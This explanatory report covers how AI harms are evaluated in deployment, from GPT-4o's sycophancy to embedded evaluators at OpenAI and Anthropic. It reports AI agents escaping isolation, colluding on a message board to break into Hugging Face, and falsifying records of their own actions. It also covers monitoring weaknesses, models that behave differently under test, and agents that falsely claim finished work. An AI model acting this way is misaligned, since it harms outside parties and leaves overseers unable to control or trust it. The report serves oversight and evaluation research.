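The live comparison misled OpenAI because it mostly measured what users liked and how much they used the model. The company says it looks at ratings, preferences between two replies, and patterns of use. People often enjoy being agreed with, so a sycophantic model can do well on all of these. A user may give a thumbs up to a reply that encourages them to quit their job, and regret quitting only months later. Ratings were also a poor guide to harm in the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied.

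The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test therefore partly measured whether users approved of a model trained to win their approval. A larger test with the same measures would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

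OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Such a test might well have caught the problem before any user saw it, since the expert testers had noticed something from conversations alone. The case is therefore poor evidence that only live observation can reveal sycophancy. Evaluators could have found the behaviour in transcripts, but they would have had to follow up with users to learn how many people it harmed. OpenAI has published neither an estimate of that number nor the size of its A/B test.

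After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns from expert testers block a release even when the A/B results looked good.

### How companies evaluate their agents

Many companies depend on similar live measures. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed or were piloting agents, and surveyed people working on 86 such systems. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring.

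In the survey, 74% of respondents said that people checked their agent's work, and 52% used a model as a grader. Only 31 people answered this question. Their answers show that human checking is common, but respondents could choose several methods, so the results don't quite support the claim in the paper's abstract that 74% depend primarily on human checking.

Teams worked this way for practical reasons. Some needed months to build a set of test tasks, and others had customers whose needs varied too much for one set to cover. For many tasks, teams also had no quick way to tell whether the agent had been right. One team's agent helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, and the team learns of mistakes during live use, through financial losses or delays for patients.

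Some teams released the agent to their own employees first, because mistakes do less harm internally and experts are nearby. This is a sensible first stage, but employees may be better than customers at spotting errors and less likely to push an agent into breaking the rules.

In the survey, 80% of respondents said they had built their agents to increase productivity and 12% to reduce risk. The teams interviewed commonly measured success by how long a task took. An A/B test based on time could favour an agent that finishes sooner because it skips a safety check. The sample came largely from the researchers' professional networks and from teams willing to talk, so these percentages may not hold for companies in general.

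### Procedures for planning a field test

Three American initiatives set out ways to plan this kind of work. Only one has published results from testing AI systems with people.

CIRCLE, from Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, is a six-stage procedure. Its authors illustrate it with a school that worries about teachers and students relying too heavily on a chatbot:

| Stage | What the evaluator does in the school example | Document produced |
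|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Asks teachers, school leaders and the community what concerns them, and defines over-reliance | Context brief |
| Identify | Decides what would count as evidence, such as teachers leaving decisions to the chatbot | Evaluation design plan |
| Represent | Runs trials with teachers of varied seniority and experience with AI | Evaluation execution plan |
| Compare | Checks how often teachers review quizzes the chatbot wrote, using transcripts and students' results | Findings report |
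| Learn | Discusses the results with the people affected | Insights brief |
| Extend | Monitors classrooms and schools for changes over time | Monitoring plan |

The first stage addresses the weakness that the GPT-4o case exposed, because it makes the evaluator name the harm before choosing a measure. CIRCLE also recommends recruiting people who don't use AI, since AI can affect them too. However, its instruction to cover the system's known failures in participants' training could distort the results. A teacher who has just heard that the chatbot makes mistakes may check its quizzes more carefully than usual, and the trial would then understate over-reliance.

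The school is hypothetical, and Schwartz and colleagues report no field results. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, describes field tests and adversarial tests that an evaluator could plan with the procedure.

FRAME, a forum based at Virginia State University, is also still a proposal. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) plan to have large panels of people work through realistic tasks online and report when they used, corrected or abandoned an AI system. Scripted chatbot sessions would cover the same tasks for comparison. Organisations would pay to sponsor trials, but the university's policies would govern the methods and publication.

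Despite the paper's title, FRAME would recreate an organisation's work with invented tasks, partly to protect private data, rather than observe its live system. Its evidence would therefore be closer to that from the controlled studies in which people use a model. Schwartz and Waters say they would use safer substitutes for severe emotional dependence because studying it directly would be unethical.

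The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the third initiative, ARIA. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (NIST, 2024) sets out three levels of testing. Model testing uses prepared prompts. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules, and in field testing they use it normally. NIST (2025) reports on a pilot in which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues evaluated seven applications from five organisations. The tasks used harmless stand-ins for more serious risks. For example, revealing the ending of a television series stood in for leaking private or dangerous information.

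These are NIST's example scores for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The scores can't be compared between applications, but within each one they show how much the method can matter. The meal planner looked riskiest when tested with prepared prompts, whereas the television guide looked riskiest in field testing. This is only weak evidence that field tests find different problems, because there were just three prepared prompts for the television guide and eight for the meal planner, and the field-testing score includes users' opinions, which the model-testing score doesn't. Trained annotators gave the television guide's field tests 3.58, whereas the users' own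 answers came to 5.00.

In 111 of the pilot's 741 initial judgements, annotators couldn't determine from the transcripts whether an application had broken its rules.

ARIA's field tests took place in what NIST calls "pseudo-real world conditions". As instructed, testers imagined they wanted to plan a meal or a trip, then said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Nobody checked whether they did, so the pilot couldn't measure any harm that followed. NIST has since drafted a more general planning framework called TEVV-Athlon and is asking for comments on it, according to a notice from UMBC (2026), a university in Maryland.

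### Ethical and legal limits

Observing a harm directly means letting it happen to someone. This is easier to justify if the harm is small and reversible, or if current practice is already causing harm and the new model might reduce it. Penda could argue that officers were making many mistakes without AI Consult and would still make every decision themselves. Giving people a chatbot to see whether it worsens their delusions is much harder to justify. For a harm like that, the evaluator can study a milder warning sign or follow people who already use the system, and should decide in advance when to intervene.

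A user's consent doesn't cover other people. In 2026, developers tested agents that were connected to live systems, and the agents affected outside organisations that hadn't agreed to take part. An agent test therefore needs technical limits as well as consent forms. Some teams in the study by Pan and colleagues give their agents read-only access, or check the agents' changes in a sandbox before applying them.

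Article 60 of the EU's AI Act sets conditions for real-world tests of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, before they go on the market. The provider must submit a plan to the national authority and get its approval, which the law generally presumes if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The provider must also protect vulnerable participants, report serious incidents, and suspend the test if it can't fix the cause of an incident.

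Article 61 requires participants' informed consent. The provider must explain the test's purpose, conditions and duration, and how participants can ask to have a decision reversed or disregarded. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Article 60 makes an exception for law enforcement if asking for consent would prevent the test, but the test must then have no negative effect on participants.

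These rules would protect someone whose job application a test system wrongly rejected, but they make some harms difficult to study. A year is too short to observe the full course of a dependence that develops slowly, and no provider can reverse the effects of a conversation that has already changed what a person did. The rules probably wouldn't have applied to OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o, because a general chatbot isn't usually a high-risk system under the Act.

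Article 72 applies after a high-risk system goes on the market. The provider must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from the organisations that use it. The article doesn't require a comparison group, so a provider could follow the plan without learning whether its system caused the recorded problems.

Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Since Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems, its monitoring duty should in practice begin on the same dates.

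## Placing outside evaluators inside the developer

AI developers also use their own models, often long before the public can. Their staff have agents write code, run experiments and test other models. These agents can harm outsiders too. In July 2026, agents taking part in a hacking test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A study of OpenAI's customers would have missed this, because no customer was involved.

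An outside evaluator could ask the developer for transcripts of its agents' work. But whether a harmful action succeeds also depends on what the developer has in place to stop it. Suppose the developer relies on monitoring software that flags suspicious actions for staff to review. Then

chance of stopping a harmful action = coverage × detection × response

Coverage is the share of harmful actions that happen where the software is monitoring, detection is the share of those that it flags, and response is the share of flags that staff act on in time. With hypothetical values of 90%, 80% and 70%, the developer would stop about half of all harmful actions. An evaluator can use transcripts exported from the monitoring system to help measure detection, but not coverage or response, because the transcripts leave out sessions the software never monitored and don't show what staff did about the flags.

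Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model before release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident. This is right for most of the agents involved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 95% of them to a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

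However, outsiders can test unreleased models remotely. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Remote evaluators mostly lack access to the systems and staff around the model.

### What employee-like access involves

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose giving independent evaluators the same access as employees who assess similar risks, or as senior alignment researchers. The evaluators would usually work in the developer's offices, as inspectors already do in banking, nuclear power and meat production. The paper sets out seven choices that the two sides would have to agree on:

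| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | At least all three |
| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure, staff, documents | All three, with reasons given for any refusal |
| How long does it last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after an event, or unannounced | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
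| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protections | Agree on all of them in advance |
| What do evaluators publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or another oversight body, or a government | A senior employee, then the board or oversight body; eventually a government if these fail |

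Access to infrastructure, staff and documents lets evaluators check one source against another. If a manager says that staff review every flag within a day, evaluators can check the records and ask the reviewers. Continuous access matters because developers often change their agents' tools and permissions, so an evaluation done in March may be out of date by June.

Charnock and colleagues also argue that working on site is more secure. Remote evaluators need credentials that work over the internet, whereas on-site evaluators can use the developer's own devices. In 2026, attackers stole one of the keys that METR, an outside evaluator, used to access public models, according to its *Updates* page, although METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

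On-site evaluators may overhear trade secrets, and what they find could damage the developer's reputation or expose it to legal claims. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away and making them wait before joining a competitor. They also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. If developers mostly withdrew from assessments that were going badly, the published reports would make the industry look safer than it is. Announcing each assessment when it starts would at least make withdrawals visible.

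Much of the paper's case rests on comparisons with other industries, since it had only two short assessments of AI developers to draw on.

### Testing the monitoring systems

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, this was the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. One could cause the software to misclassify agents' activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR said this flaw was "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Because the flaw affected which activity was monitored, an evaluator could have read every monitored transcript carefully and still not found it.

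In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring and also found several new weaknesses.

Like other constructed tests, these exercises can show that harmful behaviour could go unnoticed, but not how often agents behave harmfully in their ordinary work.

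### What being on site added to the transcripts

After the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood went to OpenAI to find out how the agents had behaved and why. They planned a two-day visit but returned twice and spent six days there in total. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

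Their report describes how the available evidence changed with each visit:

| Visit (2026) | Transcripts | Message-board entries | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | Too little time and too many doubts about the data for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | A check showed that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
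| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | The investigators could work out who wrote what and how the agents' joint projects developed |

For the check in early August, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI then ran a larger check on roughly 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity. It had originally selected the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of a break-in. A grader could have labelled all of them correctly and still missed most of the activity.

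OpenAI then provided a larger set, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. When the investigators traced another 100 messages, they found the likely author of 99. They conclude that the agents in the final set were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board. That is slightly too confident for a sample of 100, since one failure is compatible with a missing share of about 5%. Many of the transcripts also had gaps, so the investigators estimate that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the activity.

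The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had compiled the data. The investigators had been misreading some of the messages because they thought a recurring label referred to a phase of a project. They learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one directing much of the work.

Much of what the visits added was therefore more transcripts and a better understanding of how OpenAI had chosen them. Charnock and colleagues accept that remote evaluators could have asked for the same things, and these investigators negotiated some of their data requests between visits. The case is good evidence that evaluators need to question the people who supply the records, but weaker evidence that they need to be in the building. Being there probably did get them answers faster.

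### What the investigators still couldn't check

The investigators couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read an agent's stated reasons for joining the attack, but they couldn't change one detail of the situation and see whether the agent would join again.

The investigators also had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request what they needed. This mattered because in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of some of its own actions. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

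Three people also couldn't read everything, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The investigators therefore relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced more than 1,000 pages of analysis, too much to check thoroughly. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. Its analyses often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript, which may have made that agent's behaviour seem more innocent than it was.

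The investigation also didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in extended or whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. The report therefore provides detailed evidence about the agents' behaviour but little information about how much harm Hugging Face suffered.

### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic has since agreed to a larger and longer arrangement. In October 2026, Reuters reported that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

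| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators can publicly challenge |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, which is Accenture's AI business, and talking to Hugging Face about a possible role.

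Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. It can study what Anthropic's own agents do and how staff respond, but not customers' conversations with Claude. An evaluator with this access couldn't find out how often Claude gives people like James bad financial advice, or whether they lose money by following it. This kind of embedded assessment provides evidence about a developer's internal use of its models, but it can't replace studies of the people who use its products.

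Early results from the new arrangement are hard to identify. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It lists both as external reviews, and its short descriptions don't mention the embedded staff. Those staff may have contributed, but the reviews aren't clear evidence of what employee-like access can reveal.

### OpenAI's four assessors

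In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would take part:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Scale and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect this | Six people for four months; two public reports |
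| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a longer follow-up intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training, to help find and fix problems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings to be published |

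Like METR's work at Anthropic, these first assessments focus on training and internal use. Goodfire's role seems closer to consulting than inspection. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying its own researchers are the "primary audience" for that work.

Critics quickly objected that the terms didn't meet Altman's pledge. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)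 adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and can ask the company for formal statements about things they learn informally.

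These replies may justify starting with a limited programme, but they don't show that it meets the pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The blog thezvi calls the assessors credible and their investigations valuable, but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

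The limits matter more for some questions than for others. Transluce can probably judge a set of alignment tests without reading Slack. But an evaluator who reads staff messages could learn that a team had stopped using one of the tests, which the evaluator might not have thought to ask about. Finding unexpected problems like this is one of the main reasons to want employee-like access.

### Who controls what the public learns

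Publication terms have varied widely, even for work by the same organisation. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol remotely in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report included more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one.

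The newer agreements give evaluators more protection. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement.

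Transluce controls its own report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because one such model ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal-only model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings, but not the public.

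Developers have trade secrets to protect, and the same information can be important for judging a risk. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that this leads to disputes. Letting evaluators say whether a redaction affected their conclusions helps, but readers still have to trust the evaluators' answer.

Another objection is that evaluators depend on the companies they assess. METR accepts access and tokens from developers but no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research* page. It used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits in the Hugging Face investigation. Transluce will also work unpaid, and OpenAI will pay for the computing. METR had recently raised about $71 million in commitments, so losing the credits would probably matter less to it than losing access.

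Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell how different the report would have been if OpenAI had been legally required to let the evaluators in.

Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI can approve individual members of the assessors' teams. This objection is weaker on its own, since governments must consent to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency sends them. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are reasonable grounds. It matters more that OpenAI and Anthropic choose which organisations do the reviews and how much access each gets.

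The assessors' teams are also still small compared with the companies they examine. Charnock and colleagues say few organisations are qualified to do this work, and those that take it on may have to move staff away from pre-release model testing.

### What the law requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires the developers that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. It calls for them to have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out. A developer might argue that a remote connection to the model is enough, while an evaluator might want to see the monitoring system.

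Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they are complying with that part of the law. An auditor may need access to internal records, but checking compliance is a narrower task than looking for unknown risks. For example, if a developer's framework left some of its agents unmonitored, an auditor could find that the developer had followed the framework without discovering what those agents were doing.

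## Deciding when direct observation is needed

Field trials, staged releases and embedded assessments cost far more than reading transcripts, and some of them expose people to harm. An evaluator should use them only if cheaper evidence can't settle the claim, and whether it can depends on how the claim is worded. "The chatbot tells people in debt to save before paying off their cards" is a claim about replies, so an evaluator who knows which users are in debt can check it in transcripts. "People in debt lose money because of the chatbot" is also a claim about what those people do after the conversation, which the transcripts don't record.

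The need for direct observation also depends on whether the evaluator wants to find a problem or rule one out. Dangerous advice in a transcript is reason enough to fix a model, but sound advice doesn't show that the model's users are safe.

### Five questions to ask about a claim

| Question | Records or tests are enough when | Otherwise, add |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harm complete within the transcript? | The text or action is harmful whoever asked and whatever followed | Facts about the user, the system or later events |
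| Can the evaluator supply the missing facts about the user? | The facts existed at the time, and the user or a record can provide them | Interviews, follow-up or a study with people |
| Can the evaluator reproduce the inputs and system state? | A replay or sandbox responds as the live system would have | Checks on a sample of live runs |
| Does the model behave differently when tested? | Rates match in test-like and deployment-like versions of the same task | Records of live use |
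| Does the harm consist in what people or institutions do later? | The damage doesn't depend on anyone's later choices | A controlled study, follow-up or a field trial |

The evaluator should answer all five questions, because the same evidence can be enough for one and not for another. An evaluator can tell from the text alone that instructions for making a nerve gas are harmful. But if a model refuses to write them only because it recognises the test, its refusal is little evidence of how it would behave in deployment.

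Few kinds of content are harmful regardless of how they are used. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give AI-generated child sexual abuse material as one example. They originally listed non-consensual intimate images too, but withdrew that example after someone pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person shown has consented. A grader reading the transcript can't tell either, but an investigator could ask the person.

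Reproducing a situation is often harder than supplying a fact about the user. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank screens its customer-service agents in simulation before customers use them. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes under ten minutes, and the screening has caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. But tools that would change something, such as a customer's account, return invented responses, so the simulation doesn't test delays, side effects or whether changes persist. Nubank also evaluates its agents live.

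Users' later messages are even harder to reproduce. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that past conversations alone can't determine what produces a user's next message, which may depend on the model's reply, the interface and the user's own choices.

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment. If a model behaves differently in test-like and deployment-like versions of a task, the evaluator should rely on live records to assess that behaviour.

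The last question applies to institutions as well as users. Suppose a hospital finds a model's summaries of scans so accurate that it stops having a second doctor check them. The summaries in the log might be as accurate as before, but more of their errors would reach patients.

When records aren't enough, the evaluator should look for the least intrusive evidence that is. Reading private conversations invades people's privacy but doesn't expose them to new risks, whereas a trial with consenting volunteers exposes them to new risks without invading their privacy. Some direct observation may avoid both problems, such as checking a database to see whether an agent made a booking.

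### Carrying a result from one setting to another

Evaluators rarely have evidence from the exact setting a claim is about. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) works out when experimental results from one population can be applied to another where nobody has run the experiment. In its main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the researchers can weight the age-specific effects from Los Angeles by New York's age distribution.

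The same calculation works for a rate of harm:

deployment rate = Σ_z P(harm | z) × P*(z)

Here z is a type of user or situation, P(harm | z) is the harm rate for that type in the test, and P*(z) is its share of deployment. The formula is correct only if z covers every difference between the test and deployment that changes the chance of harm. Pearl and Bareinboim call such a set of variables S-admissible, meaning that once the evaluator knows z, learning which setting someone is in adds no information about whether they will come to harm.

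Suppose a chatbot answers questions about medicines, and in a test it harms 1% of users who take one medicine and 8% of those who take several. Users who take several medicines make up 10% of the test group but 40% of the deployed product's users.

| Setting | One medicine | Several medicines | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 1% of users harmed, 90% share | 8% of users harmed, 10% share | 1.7% |
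| Deployment, after reweighting | 1% of users harmed, 60% share | 8% of users harmed, 40% share | 3.8% |
| Deployment, if users also check less | 2% of users harmed, 60% share | 16% of users harmed, 40% share | 7.6% |

The last row shows what happens if deployed users check the advice with a pharmacist less often than the testers did, and this doubles the rate of harm in both groups. The true rate is then 7.6%, but an evaluator who reweights the test results will still get 3.8%. The evaluator could not detect the mistake from the test results or the mix of users in deployment.

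*Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026), a tutorial on clinical trials, makes the same distinction. Reweighting can partly correct for a different mix of patients, but not for a change in how patients respond, for example because standard care has improved. If researchers can't redo the analysis, the tutorial recommends restricting use to the kinds of patients for whom the trial provides strong evidence.

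The evaluator can sometimes correct the estimate by adding to z whether the user checks the advice. Suppose only people who don't check the advice come to harm, and 40% of each group in the test didn't check. The harm rates among those who didn't check must have been 2.5% and 20%. If a survey finds that 80% of deployed users in each group don't check, the group rates become 2% and 16%, and the formula gives 7.6%.

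A confident reply may discourage checking, so the evaluator has to measure how often people check while using the chatbot, not how often they did before. Pearl and Bareinboim show that variables affected by the treatment need this different weighting. The reweighting also assumes that people who skip the check in deployment are like those who skipped it in the test. If users in deployment mostly skip it for easy questions, the reweighted estimate will be too high.

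A convenient substitute for z can make the estimate worse. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. The Los Angeles result needs adjusting if New Yorkers are older, but not if the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers learn the language younger. The data on language skills can't distinguish these cases. Similarly, if users in deployment write shorter messages about their symptoms than testers did, they might be less ill, or they might be typing on their phones.

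Reweighting also magnifies uncertainty about groups that were small in the test. If the test had 1,000 users, the 8% is eight of the 100 who took several medicines. The 95% interval for that group runs from about 3.5% to 15%, so the reweighted rate could be from about 2% to 7% even if the 1% figure is exact. An evaluator who expects this group to be common in deployment should recruit more of its members for the test.

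More elaborate statistical methods still require knowing what differs between evaluation and deployment. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers an alternative to reweighting for evaluations whose human raters differ from those in deployment, for example because people with weaker English dropped out, but it can't correct for a difference that nobody recorded. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) compares several methods on a simulated experiment about whether AI helps people find software defects, with years of experience as z. The simulation made it possible to check the methods' answers. A company using real data would have to argue that experience was the difference that mattered.

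If the evaluator can't measure a difference, it can at least report how large the difference would have to be to change the decision. For example, if a developer would accept a harm rate of up to 5%, the estimate of 3.8% supports release only if unmeasured differences raise the rate by less than about a third.

### Joining results from separate studies

The harm-rate formula lets an evaluator multiply context shares from logs, behaviour rates from a replay and harm probabilities from a study with people. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that sound results from separate studies don't automatically support a combined conclusion. The evaluator first has to check that the studies match in the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. A replay of this year's model and a study of how people used last year's model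 fail this check because they concern different objects.

Studies can match in all five respects and still mislead. In one of Reynolds's examples, several AI systems draft legal memos, and lawyers catch 90% of the defects across all the drafts. The systems with high benchmark scores mostly fail by leaving out an important case, which is hard to notice. The low-scoring systems mostly invent citations, which are easy to catch. The 90% average therefore overstates how well review works for the high-scoring systems. Chatbots could have a similar problem if a newer model gives bad advice less often but makes it more convincing.

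Reynolds also cites legal research tools that companies advertised as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. When researchers tested products from two of the companies, each product hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

An evaluator can avoid combining results from separate studies by measuring the final outcome in the deployment setting. Reynolds imagines a law firm that does this with 200 memos on each of two kinds of question. Review by lawyers cuts the number of defective memos from 38 to 1 for questions about termination clauses, but only from 52 to 18 for questions about notice periods. These invented results would be enough for the firm to allow the tool for termination questions but not for notice questions, whatever the model's benchmark score. They would no longer be enough if the firm changed the model or the database.

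### A model falsely reports finished work

*MCAIR* (2026) defines this failure as an agent claiming in its final report that it completed a task when it didn't. Completing a task without reporting it doesn't count.

Graders can identify some misleading reports from a full transcript. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. A grader can catch this by comparing the report with the list of files the agent opened, without observing the user.

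Other false reports are harder to detect from the record. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the state of the software they were working on. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, the types of agent that explicitly declare a task complete falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. Model graders often accepted these claims. Some agents had looked up information without changing anything, and the graders treated their long series of actions as a sign of success.

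The least intrusive evidence that suffices is therefore a complete log plus an automatic check of the final state, run on a sandboxed copy. To estimate how often false success happens in deployment, the developer can run the same check on a random sample of real jobs. The study found more false success on easier tasks, so a benchmark of hard problems could understate the rate in a product that people mostly use for simple ones.

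The evidence behind a check is insufficient if customers keep finding unfinished work in jobs that passed it. For example, a script might confirm that a refund request exists but not that the bank accepted it.

### A chatbot gives the public medical advice

Clinicians can use transcripts, along with any medical facts users agree to supply, to judge whether a chatbot gives unsafe advice. To find out whether people make worse decisions with the chatbot than without it, the evaluator needs to know what they decide. In Bean and colleagues' study, participants often failed to use correct suggestions from the chatbots, and simulated patients didn't reproduce this failure.

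A randomised study with volunteers is the least intrusive way to get sufficient evidence for the claim about decisions. The volunteers work through written medical scenarios, so nobody's own health depends on the answers, and a control group uses its normal sources. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends stating the population, task, organisational setting and AI system to which the results should apply, and what further evidence would be needed to apply the results more widely. It also warns that results from participants familiar with AI may not hold for others, which matters here because volunteers from an online research site may know chatbots better than many patients do.

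To estimate the rate of bad decisions in deployment, the evaluator can reweight the study's results using records of who asks about what. The evaluator should also survey consenting users about what they did next, including whether they checked the advice. If users with similar symptoms delay care much more often than the volunteers did, the study isn't a good guide to deployment, and the evaluator should follow patients or run a trial in a clinic. A claim that the chatbot worsens people's health needs this kind of evidence from the start, because choosing the right service in a written scenario isn't a health outcome.

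### A companion product creates dependence over months

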